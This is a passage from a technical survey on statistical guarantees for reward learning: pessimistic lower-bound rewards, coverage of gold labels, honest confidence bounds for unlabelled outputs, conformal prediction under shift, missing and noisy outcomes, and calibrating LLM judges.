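This holds for every π at once, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as the best policy whose answers have small widths. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a similar result for any target policy that the data cover. If D advice is really worth 0.9, the company will miss out on it but still do almost as well as it could have with only A, B and C.

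The reference policy is a natural comparison. If the company drew its gold sample at random from that policy's answers, the sample covers the kinds of answers the policy gives. In the four-kinds example, the average width over the gold sample's mix of A, B and C is about 0.07, so the trained policy can be at most 0.13 worse than the assistant that gave that mix.

The KL penalty helps a little. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under the penalty makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1, which keeps the policy close to the gold sample's support, but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, which hardly constrains the policy.

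Finally, training has to find the policy with the highest average lower-bound reward, or come close. Any gap below that maximum adds the same amount to the possible shortfall in true reward, and nobody can guarantee a limit on that gap for a large language model. The first step does not depend on successful optimisation, though, so the trained policy's average lower-bound reward is still a valid lower bound on its quality.

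### How the shortfall shrinks with more data

Jin and colleagues prove the inequality for a sequence of decisions, such as a conversation with several turns. The shortfall is at most twice the sum of the average widths at each turn, and each width has to allow for uncertainty about the later turns as well as about the reward. In a linear model with the elliptical width from the previous section, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded sequences, provided that the records contain the best policy's actions often enough, even if they contain no others. According to the paper, no method can improve on this bound in this setting, except by factors that depend on the number of features and turns.

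The guarantee's main condition on the data is that each recorded outcome follows the real-world distribution of outcomes for that action in that situation. The company can still use early results to decide which conversations to follow up next. But if users whose plans went badly stop replying, the recorded outcomes will be too favourable and the guarantee will fail.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express the result through a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy gives an answer and how often that answer appears in the data. When there is a single best option, C* is 1 divided by that option's share of the data. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the shortfall for N labels is at most

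2 √( C* log(2m/δ) / N ),

as long as N is at least 8C* log(1/δ). With 300 labels, 21 kinds and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.31 if the best kind has 280 of the labels. If the best kind has only a tenth of them, the limit is 0.95, which is almost no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the limit takes four times as many labels.

These figures assume that one kind of advice is best for everyone. When the best kind depends on the prompt, the limit on the loss grows with the number of different situations, S, and includes a term of order S/N for situations whose best option never appears in the data. Almost every prompt to an assistant is new, so the company would have to group prompts or describe them by features to get any guarantee.

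Pessimism is not always the best rule, even when the data favour it. If there is only one situation and the best option supplies more than half of the data, the shortfall from choosing the most common option shrinks exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of their width achieves the best possible rate both in that case and when the best option is rarer. A very large multiplier amounts to choosing the most common option, while a multiplier of zero removes the penalty. With two or more situations, this conflict disappears and their pessimistic rule is close to optimal for every value of C*.

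### Guarantees for preference data

Preferences between two answers depend only on the difference between their rewards, so a lower bound on one answer's reward needs a baseline. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses the average reward of the answers in the dataset. Its method splits the preference data into parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and rescales each policy to the baseline. It then gives every answer a probability proportional to the lowest value that any rescaled policy gives it, so an answer is likely only if all the policies give it a high value.

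With a finite set of prompts and answers, the number of comparisons this method needs depends on how well the data support one good policy, whereas ordinary DPO needs data that support every policy it might learn. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO also avoided that requirement, but the developer had to know the probability of each answer under the model that produced it, or have a policy that the dataset supports well. The company knows these probabilities for its own assistant, but some public datasets contain answers from proprietary models whose probabilities are secret. Barla and colleagues report that their method consistently improved on DPO for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well with 34 billion.

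In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) apply pessimism to best-of-n sampling by keeping the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward. The expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of comparisons. Their reward model allows some raters to be less reliable than others, or even to systematically prefer worse answers.

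In both papers the true reward is the one that generates people's preferences, so the guarantees limit the loss from having too few comparisons but not the loss from a bias the raters share.

### Why gold labels limit the guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove a bound that separates the contribution of labelled data from that of unlabelled data. Their penalised method has a shortfall of at most

(2c r_max / (1 − γ)²) √( d³ζ₁ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + (4 r_max / (1 − γ)) √( d²ζ₂ / (N₀C₀) ).

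N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each dataset supports the best policy, and larger values here mean better support. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The number of features is d, the largest possible reward is r_max, and c is a constant. ζ₁ and ζ₂ grow only logarithmically with the amount of data.

The first term reflects uncertainty about how one situation leads to the next, and unlimited unlabelled data would remove it. The second term reflects uncertainty about the reward and shrinks only with more labelled examples. Only the second term matters for an assistant that gives a single answer.

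That term is very large for a small gold sample. With four features, 189 labels, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0 and δ = 5%, it equals 3.7 even if the gold sample has the same mix of answers as the best policy. The company would need about 3,400 gold labels to bring it below 1, which is the largest possible shortfall. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the shortfall scales than for calculating a limit on its size for the company.

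Zhu and colleagues need a condition they call "semi-coverage". Coverage here refers to the presence of data, not to confidence bounds. The labelled data must cover the best policy, and the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover every policy. The second requirement is plausible when unlabelled data are plentiful and varied, and it matters when decisions affect later situations. For a single answer, the gold sample only has to cover the best policy.

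Their bound on the shortfall has four terms. Two of them concern the estimation of long-run value and have no counterpart in a single-answer problem. The third is 2αR_max, where α is the chance that a lower bound is too high and R_max is the largest reward, and the fourth is

c₁ √B* × (typical gap between the true and the lower-bound reward),

where c₁ is a constant and the gap is a root mean square over the labelled data. B* is the same kind of ratio as C*. If the best policy gives only C advice, which has 9 of the 189 gold labels, B* is 21 and the typical gap counts about 4.6 times. Both terms are written here for γ = 0. For training on predicted rewards without a penalty, Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar expression in which the ratio is the largest over all policies. With no gold labels for D, that ratio is infinite.

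A small simulation supports this comparison. An agent had two moves to reach a corner of a three-by-three grid. The researchers gave it 120 labelled observations from a policy that mostly moved optimally, plus unlabelled observations of random moves. The agent earned more reward when trained with the penalty than without it. The difference shrank as the researchers made the labelled moves more random, which brought the labelled data closer to supporting every policy.

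The theorem assumes only pointwise bounds, which are much easier to obtain than simultaneous ones. However, the chance that at least one bound fails grows with the number of possible answers, while the term 2αR_max does not. Zhu and colleagues require α to approach zero as the sample grows. For a single choice among m kinds, it would be prudent to make α small compared with 1/m, but pointwise bounds then become almost as hard to obtain as simultaneous ones.

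### Is pessimism better than the alternatives?

An upper limit on the shortfall of a pessimistic policy does not show that other policies do worse. Xiao and colleagues compare three rules for choosing among m options, each with at least one observation and an average reward between 0 and 1. Each rule adds b/√n to the sample mean of an option with n observations, then picks the option with the highest total. The greedy rule sets b to zero, so it compares the sample means themselves. The pessimistic rule uses a negative b to compare lower bounds, and the optimistic rule uses a positive b to compare upper bounds.

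All three rules are provably nearly *minimax optimal*, which means that no rule has a much smaller worst-case shortfall. Every rule has a worst-case shortfall at least of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least observed option. Rules with b between −√(2 log(m/δ)) and +√(2 log(m/δ)), for a suitable δ, come within a logarithmic factor of that lower bound.

A rarely observed option can cause a loss in two ways. It may be the best option, but the pessimistic rule rejects it because its width is large. Or it may be a bad option that looks good by chance, so the greedy or optimistic rule picks it. The largest possible loss is similar in both cases. This is consistent with the inequalities derived above, which each allow a shortfall of up to twice the largest width when any option could be the best.

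Rashidinejad and colleagues also study the worst case but find a large gap between the greedy and pessimistic rules, because the two papers consider different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of observations of each option and allow any option to be the best, including the least observed one. Rashidinejad and colleagues require the best option to have at least a certain share of the data but let the others be arbitrarily rare. The greedy rule is dangerous in the second set because a rare bad option can look excellent, and the pessimistic rule is safe there because the best option has a small width.

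The result from Xiao and colleagues is also weak when some options have very few observations. If n_min is 1, no rule can guarantee a small shortfall, so knowing that all three rules are near-optimal barely helps in choosing between them. A language model has many possible answers with no gold labels, and the theorem does not cover them.

The rules differ more clearly on individual problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has many observations. Optimism does well if there is a good option and every worse option has many observations, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose 5 of 10 options, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the others have one observation each. The theoretical limit on the shortfall is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. With two options, the figure is only 50%. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did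 best when the data came mostly from one of the best options, and optimism did best when good options were rare in the data. As the number of options grew, pessimism became the best of the three rules in almost all problems.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule for learning from a fixed dataset does nearly as well on every problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem. For any rule, there are problems in which its shortfall is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another nearly minimax optimal rule. Rules that meet this standard do exist when a learner can keep trying options, because a mistaken choice then produces data that correct it.

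They therefore propose judging a rule by its shortfall divided by the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by how accurately a good statistician could estimate the best option's average reward if told which option is best. The pessimistic rule's shortfall is at most the difficulty times a factor of order √log N on every problem, where N is the total number of observations. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. The proof assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

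The criterion favours pessimism partly by construction, because it gives little weight to a large shortfall when the best option is rare in the data and its value is therefore hard to estimate. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe their result as a characterisation of pessimism, which helps when the data are informative about the best option's value.

This criterion makes sense for the company if the reference policy already gives good advice fairly often and training is meant to make that advice more common. It makes less sense if the company hopes training will discover better advice than the assistant has given so far, because the criterion does little to penalise a policy that misses such advice. A company may still prefer pessimism if it considers harmful new advice worse than a missed improvement, but none of these theorems includes that judgement.

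## Whether a bound can hold for outputs with no gold labels

The guarantees for pessimism assume that the lower bounds hold for the answers the trained policy gives. In the four-kinds example, the company had no gold labels for D advice and set the reward for that advice to the floor. It can raise that reward only by making an assumption about D that it cannot confirm from the gold sample. Some common assumptions lead to bounds that look precise but are badly wrong.

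### What makes a bound honest

A method can give accurate bounds for one reward function and false ones for another, and the company does not know which reward function is the true one. Statisticians therefore judge a method over a whole class of reward functions. Let F be such a class, let x stand for a prompt together with its answer, and let ℓ(x) be the lower bound that the method computes from the gold sample. The bound is *honest* over F at level 1 − α if

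P_r( ℓ(x) ≤ r(x) ) ≥ 1 − α for every r in F,

where P_r is the probability over repeated gold samples when r is the true reward function. At the 95% level, α is 0.05.

The bound has to hold for every function in F, so a larger class generally means lower bounds. If F contains only functions that are linear in the features, the elliptical width of Hu and colleagues gives honest bounds. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the bound requires no other assumption about the reward. Honest bounds can require many labels even on support. Li (1989) proves in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression* that an honest region for a whole regression function cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. At that rate, halving the region's size takes about 16 times as many labels.

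### Two reward functions that fit every gold sample equally well

Two reward functions, r₀ and r₁, agree on A, B and C, but D advice is always worth 0 under r₀ and always worth 1 under r₁. The gold sample contains only A, B and C, so every possible gold sample has the same probability under both.

Suppose the company wants a 95% bound that is honest over all reward functions. If r₀ is true, the bound for D can exceed 0 in at most 5% of samples. The samples have the same distribution under r₁, so the same limit applies there. Even if D advice always works, D's reward is therefore at the floor at least 95% of the time and averages at most 0.05. The company could reach that average by setting D's reward to 1 at random one time in 20. The bound would still be honest, but it would be useless because it wouldn't depend on whether D advice works.

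Even a million more gold labels for A, B and C would not help, because the argument does not depend on how many there are. D's many ratings, which average 0.90, help only if the company assumes a limit on how far raters can be wrong. If it knew that raters never overstate the average value of a kind by more than 0.3, it could set D's bound at 0.60. Raters overstated A, B and C by only 0.05 to 0.10, but that does not establish a limit for D.

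Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proves a more general inequality. Take two functions in a convex class, meaning a class that also contains every mixture of its members. Let Δ be the difference between their values at x, and let ε measure how much the distribution of the data differs between them, with 0 for no difference. An interval with coverage 1 − α over the class then has an expected length of at least

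Δ (1 − α − ε/4).

In the proof, the interval has to contain each mixture's value when that mixture is true. The data look almost the same whichever mixture is true, so the interval has to contain most of the values in between at once. For D, Δ is 1 and ε is 0, so a 95% interval must have an average length of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Single answers that never recur

A similar argument applies on support if the company wants a bound for one particular answer rather than for the average of a kind. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies outcomes that are either success (1) or failure (0). The aim is an interval for a new answer's probability of success, without assuming anything about the reward function. The interval only has to contain that probability for 95% of new answers on average, when they come from the same source as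 the labelled ones.

Barber proves that if no answer ever appears twice, such an interval must also contain the actual outcome at least 95% of the time. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so the interval usually has to include 0, 1 or both. To see why, suppose half of the labelled answers succeed. Every answer may have a 50% chance of success, or half may be certain to succeed and half certain to fail, with no visible pattern. Each answer gets at most one label, so the two cases produce the same data. In the second case, a lower bound above 0 is false for every answer that is certain to fail.

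If every answer succeeds with probability p, a 95% lower bound can therefore be above the floor for at most 0.05 / (1 − p) of new answers, which is 10% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 0.9. By Barber's formula, a two-sided interval has an average length of at least 0.95 when p is 0.5 and at least 0.75 when p is 0.9, however large the sample is. The theorem does not strictly apply to text, because a language model can repeat an answer, but long conversations almost never recur.

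This result does not apply to the bounds for A, B and C, because each is a bound on the average reward for a kind of answer, and the company has several labels for each kind. To say more about single answers, the company has to assume that similar answers have similar rewards.

### A line that is right wherever there are labels

A linear reward function is a common way to make that assumption. Suppose reward depends only on an answer's length, and the gold sample contains 200 answers with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this range, the expected reward is 0.3 times the length. Beyond it, the expected reward falls steadily to 0 at length 2 and stays there. Individual outcomes vary around the expected reward with a standard deviation of 0.36.

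The company fits a line through the origin to the outcomes and computes a 95% lower bound for answers of length 3:

1. The estimated slope is 0.3 on average. The squared lengths add up to about 67, so the slope's standard error is 0.36/√67, or 0.044.
2. At length 3, the estimated reward is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.132.
3. The lower bound is 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.132, or 0.68.

The true reward at length 3 is 0. The width grows with length, but the estimate grows faster, so the lower bound rises as answers get further from the labelled ones. At length 1, the edge of the support, the bound is only 0.23. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the probability of length-3 answers relative to length-1 answers by more than 90, compared with the reference policy.

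Checking the fit would not reveal the problem, because the line is exactly right everywhere the company has labels. Collecting more labels for outputs of the same lengths would make the error worse. With 20,000 labels, the bound would be 0.88, because the width shrinks while the estimate stays at 0.90. The larger multiplier from Hu and colleagues would keep the reward at the floor with 200 labels, but their bound would be about 0.72 with 20,000. Both bounds are honest over linear functions, but the true reward function is not linear.

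### A known limit on how fast reward can change

A weaker assumption is that reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two answers:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where d is a distance that the developer computes from the features. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It lets the company extend a bound from labelled answers x′ to an unlabelled answer x by taking the best nearby bound and subtracting L times the distance:

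ℓ(x) = the largest value of ℓ(x′) − L × d(x, x′), or the floor if that is higher.

Suppose L is 1 and D is at distance 0.2 from C and 0.5 from A and B. C's bound of 0.55 gives D a bound of 0.35, and A and B give D no bound above the floor. Since the company picks the best of three results, it should start from simultaneous bounds, which lower C's bound to about 0.49 and D's to 0.29.

No honest method can improve much on this. Even if the company knew C's value exactly, the class would still include a reward function that falls at the full rate L between C and D. By the argument with r₀ and r₁, the bound for D can then exceed C's value minus 0.20 in no more than the permitted 5% of samples.

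When there are labels at many distances, a weighted average of several makes better use of them than a single neighbour. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, derive the best lower bound of this type, in a worst-case sense, for normally distributed errors. It has the form

weighted average − largest possible bias − 1.645 × standard deviation.

The largest possible bias is the most that the average could overstate the target for any reward function in the class. Many methods subtract an estimate of the bias instead of allowing for the largest possible bias. According to *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016), intervals that allow for the possible bias are more efficient than those that rely on an estimate of it.

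In the length example, the reward never changes by more than 0.3 per unit of length, so the condition holds with L = 0.3. To bound the reward at length 1, the company could average the roughly 50 labels between 0.75 and 1, with weights that fall to zero at 0.75. The weighted average length of these answers is 0.083 below 1, so the bias is at most 0.025. The weighted average of the labels is typically 0.275, with a standard deviation of 0.059, which gives a bound of about 0.15. Beyond length 1, the bound falls by 0.3 per unit of length until it reaches the floor at a length of about 1.5. It is still at the floor at length 3, where the fitted line gave 0.68.

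More labels would bring the bound at length 1 closer to the true value of 0.30, partly because the company could average over a narrower range. They would not reduce the amount the company subtracts for the distance beyond length 1.

### Why the gold sample cannot supply the limit

The company might try to estimate L from its gold labels, for example by using the steepest slope among them. In the length example, this would give about 0.3 without noise, but the estimate would be correct only by luck. If the true reward instead fell from 0.30 to 0 between lengths 1 and 1.05, L would have to be 6, but the gold sample would be the same.

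In the region the gold sample covers, the labels contain information about how fast reward changes, but Low's result implies that the company cannot use it to get substantially tighter honest bounds. Any smooth function has a rougher one close to it, with a bump at the point of interest that can be too small to detect from the data. If the class contains such functions, an honest interval has to allow for the bump even when the true function has none, so its length shrinks only at the slow rate that suits the roughest functions in the class.

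*An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) gives a benchmark for how short such an interval can be. It requires coverage over a large class of functions and measures the interval's expected length over a smaller, smoother class. The largest expected length over the smooth class is at least (½ − α) times the largest difference, at the point x being estimated, between a function in the smooth class and one in the large class that the data can barely distinguish. Cai and Low also construct intervals that come within a constant factor of this limit. For an answer off support, two functions can match on all the labelled answers and still differ by L times the distance, so the limit doesn't fall to zero with more data.

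Armstrong and Kolesár calculate how much a lower bound could gain when the true function is constant. In large samples, the standard bound that is honest under the Lipschitz condition is already 95.2% as efficient as one designed to do best for constant functions while remaining honest over the whole class. A method that appears to gain much more by estimating L must therefore have coverage below its stated level. In their simulations, popular methods that use the data to choose how widely to average had coverage well below the stated level. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* concludes that a band's width depends on the greatest roughness a researcher is willing to assume, and calls the resulting widths "essentially arbitrary" because such assumptions are hard to check.

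Low points out an exception, which is that intervals can adapt to some unknown degrees of smoothness if the function is also known to be monotone (it moves in only one direction). Knowing this would also help off support. If reward never fell as answers got longer, the bound of 0.15 at length 1 would also hold for every longer answer. In the length example that assumption is false, and no label on an answer shorter than 1 could show that it is.

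Another option is to require less coverage. Barber's survey of this work describes intervals that are correct at most points, but not all, and that can adapt to some extent. This helps little here, because training favours answers whose bounds are too high.

The company therefore has to choose L before it looks at the gold labels, using knowledge from elsewhere. It can then calculate how much D's reward depends on that choice. With C's bound at 0.55 and a distance of 0.2, D's reward reaches the floor once L is 2.75. People who know the subject may be able to judge whether advice as similar as C and D could differ in value by 0.55.

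### What reweighted conformal prediction requires

Conformal prediction gives bounds without assuming that reward is smooth. In the simplest version, the company would compute how much each rating in the gold sample overstated the outcome. With 189 labels, it would subtract the 181st smallest overstatement from a new answer's rating to get a lower bound. If the new answer comes from the same source as the gold sample, its outcome has at least a 95% chance of being at or above this bound.

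Training changes the source, and Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extend the method to this case in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by reweighting the labelled examples as Xia and colleagues do. They tested the extension on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. The ordinary method's coverage averaged 90.2% when the source stayed the same and 82.2% when it changed. The correct weights brought coverage back up to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

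The guarantee requires the weights to be known, at least up to a constant factor. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes the guarantee as exact only when the weights are known. The company is well placed to meet this requirement because it can compute each answer's probability under both the new policy and the reference policy. Tibshirani and colleagues used weights with the same exponential form that training with a KL penalty produces.

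The other requirements are harder to meet. Every answer that the new policy can give must be on support. The bound becomes uninformative well before an answer is off support, because the method also gives the new answer a weight and treats its overstatement as infinite. If this weight is more than 5% of the total, the bound drops to the floor. With 189 labels whose weights average 1, that happens to any answer that training has made more than about 10 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty allows training to make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely.

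The weights must also not depend on the gold labels used to compute the bound. Since the company trains its policy on those labels, it would have to hold some back from training. Even then, the guarantee is an average over possible gold samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that the method can give an assurance about the particular sample at hand if it runs at a stricter level. Scaling the level by the largest weight is simple but can be wasteful. In one of the paper's examples, the weight is 21 for a rare group and about 1 for everything else, so this scaling treats the whole sample as if it were 21 times smaller.

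Conformal prediction bounds the outcome of an answer, whereas the reward should reflect its expected outcome. When outcomes are either success (1) or failure (0), advice that works 80% of the time has an expected outcome of 0.8, but a 95% lower bound on whether it works this time has to be 0 in most cases. Conformal rewards would therefore give most useful advice the lowest possible reward.

### Choosing the highest of many bounds

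Any of these bounds can fail when the company uses it to choose among answers. Suppose there are 20 kinds of advice with the same true value and equal widths, and the company computes an independent 95% bound for each. It then trains the assistant to give the kind with the highest bound. Because the true values are equal, the highest bound is false whenever any of the 20 is false, which happens with probability

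1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The error in this example is small. The highest of 20 estimates is on average about 1.87 standard errors too high, so its bound exceeds the truth by only about 0.22 standard errors. Choosing that kind also does no harm, since all 20 are equally good. A false bound causes a loss when it ranks a worse kind above a better one. Suppose the company knows that one kind is worth exactly 0.60, while the others are each worth 0.40 and their estimates have standard errors of 0.12. With 20 of these worse kinds, the chance that at least one has a bound above 0.60 is about 1%. With 1,000, the chance is 37%. If this happens, the company chooses a worse kind and loses 0.20.

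Jin and colleagues require simultaneous bounds for this reason, but Zhu and colleagues assume only pointwise ones. To limit the chance that the bound is false for the trained policy's answer, their proof replaces the trained policy with the worst fixed policy and then averages over the data. For a policy fixed in advance, the chance of a false bound is at most α. But the trained policy depends on the same data as the bounds, so the replacement is not valid. With the 20 equal kinds, it would limit the chance to 5%, when the actual chance is 64%. The proofs of both main theorems use this step.

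The stated limit on the shortfall can fail too. Suppose one kind of advice is worth 0.5, has half of the gold labels and has a bound of exactly 0.5. Another 500 kinds are worth nothing and share the remaining labels. Each of their bounds is 0 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1%, independently of the others. This satisfies the assumption of pointwise bounds with α = 1%. Yet the chance that at least one worthless kind has a bound of 1 is 99.3%, and the policy then chooses such a kind. The expected shortfall is about 0.50. For a single answer, the formula from Zhu and colleagues, with the constants in their appendix, gives a limit of

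2 × 0.01 + √2 × √(0.5 × 0.01) = 0.12.

The example is extreme, because bounds based on averages of many labels rarely miss by so much. When the number of kinds, m, is finite, replacing α with mα in the formula also repairs the proof, because the chance that any bound is false is at most mα. If m stays fixed and α approaches zero, the shortfall still vanishes as the sample grows. But this repair does not help when the number of possible answers has no useful limit.

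The company could also split the gold sample, train the policy on one half and evaluate it on the other. Because the policy doesn't depend on the second half, a single pointwise bound on its average reward is valid if its answers are within the support of that half. This would show the company whether training had gone wrong, but would not prevent training from going wrong.

### Missing, wrong and outdated outcomes

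So far the gold sample has been random, correct and current, but follow-ups of real advice are unlikely to be any of these. Suppose the company contacts 300 users, and its advice worked for half of them. If 80% of the users it worked for reply, compared with 40% of the others, the company receives 180 replies, 120 of which report success. It estimates a success rate of 67% with a lower bound of 61%, although the true rate is 50%. A bound calculated this way would hold in far less than 1% of repeated samples.

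Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this problem for human ratings of AI systems. They point out that standard prediction-powered inference assumes that whether a label is missing is unrelated to the rater or the content. When people are more likely to skip some content, such as sensitive material, the intervals can miss the true value far too often. They therefore weight the correction in a prediction-powered estimate to account for differences between the labelled and target populations and for each label's chance of being missing. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In simulations, the method kept its coverage under stronger sampling bias than two standard methods did. It works when recorded features explain who replies. In the example, users reply or stay silent because of the outcome itself, so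 the method would work only if other information, such as the original rating, accounted for the difference.

Without such information, the company can still get a valid bound by counting every missing reply as a failure. The estimate is then 120 out of 300, or 40%, with a lower bound of about 35%. Missing outcomes are assigned the floor for the same reason D advice is, which is that the data would be the same if all those users had done badly.

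Wrong gold labels reduce a bound's coverage most when the sample is large. If the gold labels for A and C overstate the true outcomes by 0.1 on average, the coverage of the 95% bound falls to about 79% for C, which has nine labels, and to about 5% for A, which has 144. A loses more coverage because its smaller width leaves less room for the error. Even random mistakes cause bias when outcomes are recorded as success or failure. If 10% of such labels are wrong, advice that works 20% of the time appears to work 26% of the time, and advice that works 80% of the time appears to work 74%.

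If the company knows that the average error is at most b, it can subtract b along with the usual width. But it cannot learn b from the labels themselves. Gaikwad's working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with two possible worlds in which, on some prompts, a different one of two answers is better. With a bias parameter of 0.1, labels favour the better answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. Both worlds therefore produce the same labels, and the company cannot tell which answer is better however many it collects. Gaikwad nevertheless claims that enough labels would settle the question, but that would require the learner to see whether each label was correct. The company therefore needs an independent way to check its gold labels, and some errors may escape any check it can make.

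When outcomes arrive late, reweighting can correct for any retraining in the meantime if the new answers are still on support. But the value of the same advice may also change over six months, for example because the job market has weakened. Reweighting cannot correct for this change, and both Tibshirani and colleagues and Guerdan and colleagues assume that it does not happen.

A limit on the rate of change can also help when applied to time instead of distance. If the value of a kind of advice changes by at most 0.02 per month, a bound based on outcomes of six-month-old advice must be lowered by a further 0.12. When all the labels are equally old, this deduction is the same for every bound and leaves the ranking unchanged unless some bounds reach the floor. When the labels differ in age, the deduction favours kinds of advice with more recent labels.

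Recent labels can also mislead, because they omit the outcomes that take longest to appear. If a new diet helps people within weeks but harms some of them after a year, a sample of early outcomes will make it look better than it is. The company can avoid this by fixing the follow-up time in advance and leaving out advice that has not reached it, but the labels will then be older and need a larger deduction for change.

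## What measurements show about reward uncertainty on unfamiliar outputs

The gold sample can't be used to check the assumptions behind a bound for outputs it doesn't cover, so the best remaining evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew the true rewards. To be useful, an uncertainty width has to be larger for answers whose corrected reward is further from the true reward, and the resulting bound has to hold about as often as its confidence level states. A method can meet either requirement without the other. If every width is half as large as it should be, researchers can still use the widths to identify the least reliable rewards, but the bounds fail too often. An interval that spans the whole range of rewards always contains the true reward but gives no information about it.

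### Intervals for a policy's average

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a small gold sample to estimate the average quality of a policy's answers. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and collected answers from five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that deliberately gave confusing, low-quality answers.

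GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, produced the proxy labels, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, produced the gold labels. The gold labels are a stronger model's scores, not verified outcomes, so any bias the two models share would not show up as an error.

The direct method fits a rising curve that predicts the gold label from the proxy label, applies it to fresh answers from each policy, and averages the results. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each combination of sample size and share of gold labels. Intervals based on uncorrected judge scores never contained the true average, while the direct method's 95% intervals contained it about 85% of the time. The stacked doubly robust estimator, a more elaborate method that also uses reweighted answers from the base policy, reached about 96%.

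The direct method fell short because the curve is itself an estimate. In a further comparison, coverage was between 15% and 52% when the researchers treated the curve as exact, and between 70% and 89% when they allowed for random error in it. Coverage reached 93% to 99% when they also added the correction from prediction-powered inference, which is the average difference between each gold label and the prediction from a curve fitted without that label. A lower-bound reward must also allow for error in the curve, because with 5% gold labels more than half of the total variance can come from estimating it.

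Methods that relied on reweighting alone did much worse. Their intervals contained the true average 98% to 99% of the time, but only because they were very wide. Their estimates ranked two policies correctly in 37% to 47% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They did poorly because the base policy rarely gave the kind of answer typical of the other policies, and because the answer probabilities, which the researchers obtained from an outside provider, were unreliable. For the same model with a new seed, every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual size. Unreliable probabilities are less of a problem for a company that runs its own model.

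### Checking whether the correction carries over

Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing a correction before reusing it for a new policy. The developer obtains gold labels for 50 to 200 of the new policy's answers and averages the gold label minus the corrected score. If the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the developer should refit the correction or stop reporting an average for that policy.

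The correction fitted on the base policy passed for the new seed, the new system prompt and the larger model. It failed for the policy that gave confusing answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage figures above leave out this policy, so they describe only the cases where the correction carried over. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, and the corrected scores were 0.065 too high.

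An error of 0.31 is easy to detect, but smaller errors may not be. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.36, as in the four-kinds example, a test with 50 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.14, and a test with 200 labels has the same chance of detecting an error of 0.07. The test can also miss errors that cancel out, for example if the correction overrates career advice and underrates health advice. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest also checking the average difference within bands of similar scores.

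Training on a corrected reward would teach a policy to raise the judge's score, which none of the five policies had learned to do. Such training could also push proxy labels above the highest one in the gold sample. The fitted curve is flat beyond that point, so the corrected reward would stay the same however good or bad the answers were. The researchers flag a policy if more than 5% of its scores fall outside the labelled range.

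### When the judge's errors change with the policy

The fitted curve is accurate for a new policy if answers with the same proxy label have the same average gold label as before. This condition can fail even if the judge has not changed. Landesberg and Narayan showed this with 9,999 pairs of answers, of which about 51% had a positive gold label. The estimated average was 0.14 too low when they chose gold samples with 30% positive labels, and 0.14 too high when they chose samples with 70%. The company would have the same problem if satisfied users were more likely to answer its follow-up.

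A different correction avoids this error. It assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant, and in the same test its average error stayed below 0.007. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. If p is the share of cases that it passes, the corrected success rate is

(p − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show how this correction fails when the error rates change. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. When an agent's records are long, the judge may recognise only 60% of its successes. If that agent succeeds half the time, the judge passes 35% of its attempts, and the formula gives a success rate of 36% instead of 50%. In an earlier analysis, which the researchers cite but did not rerun, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the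 shortest records but only 18% to 48% in the longest.

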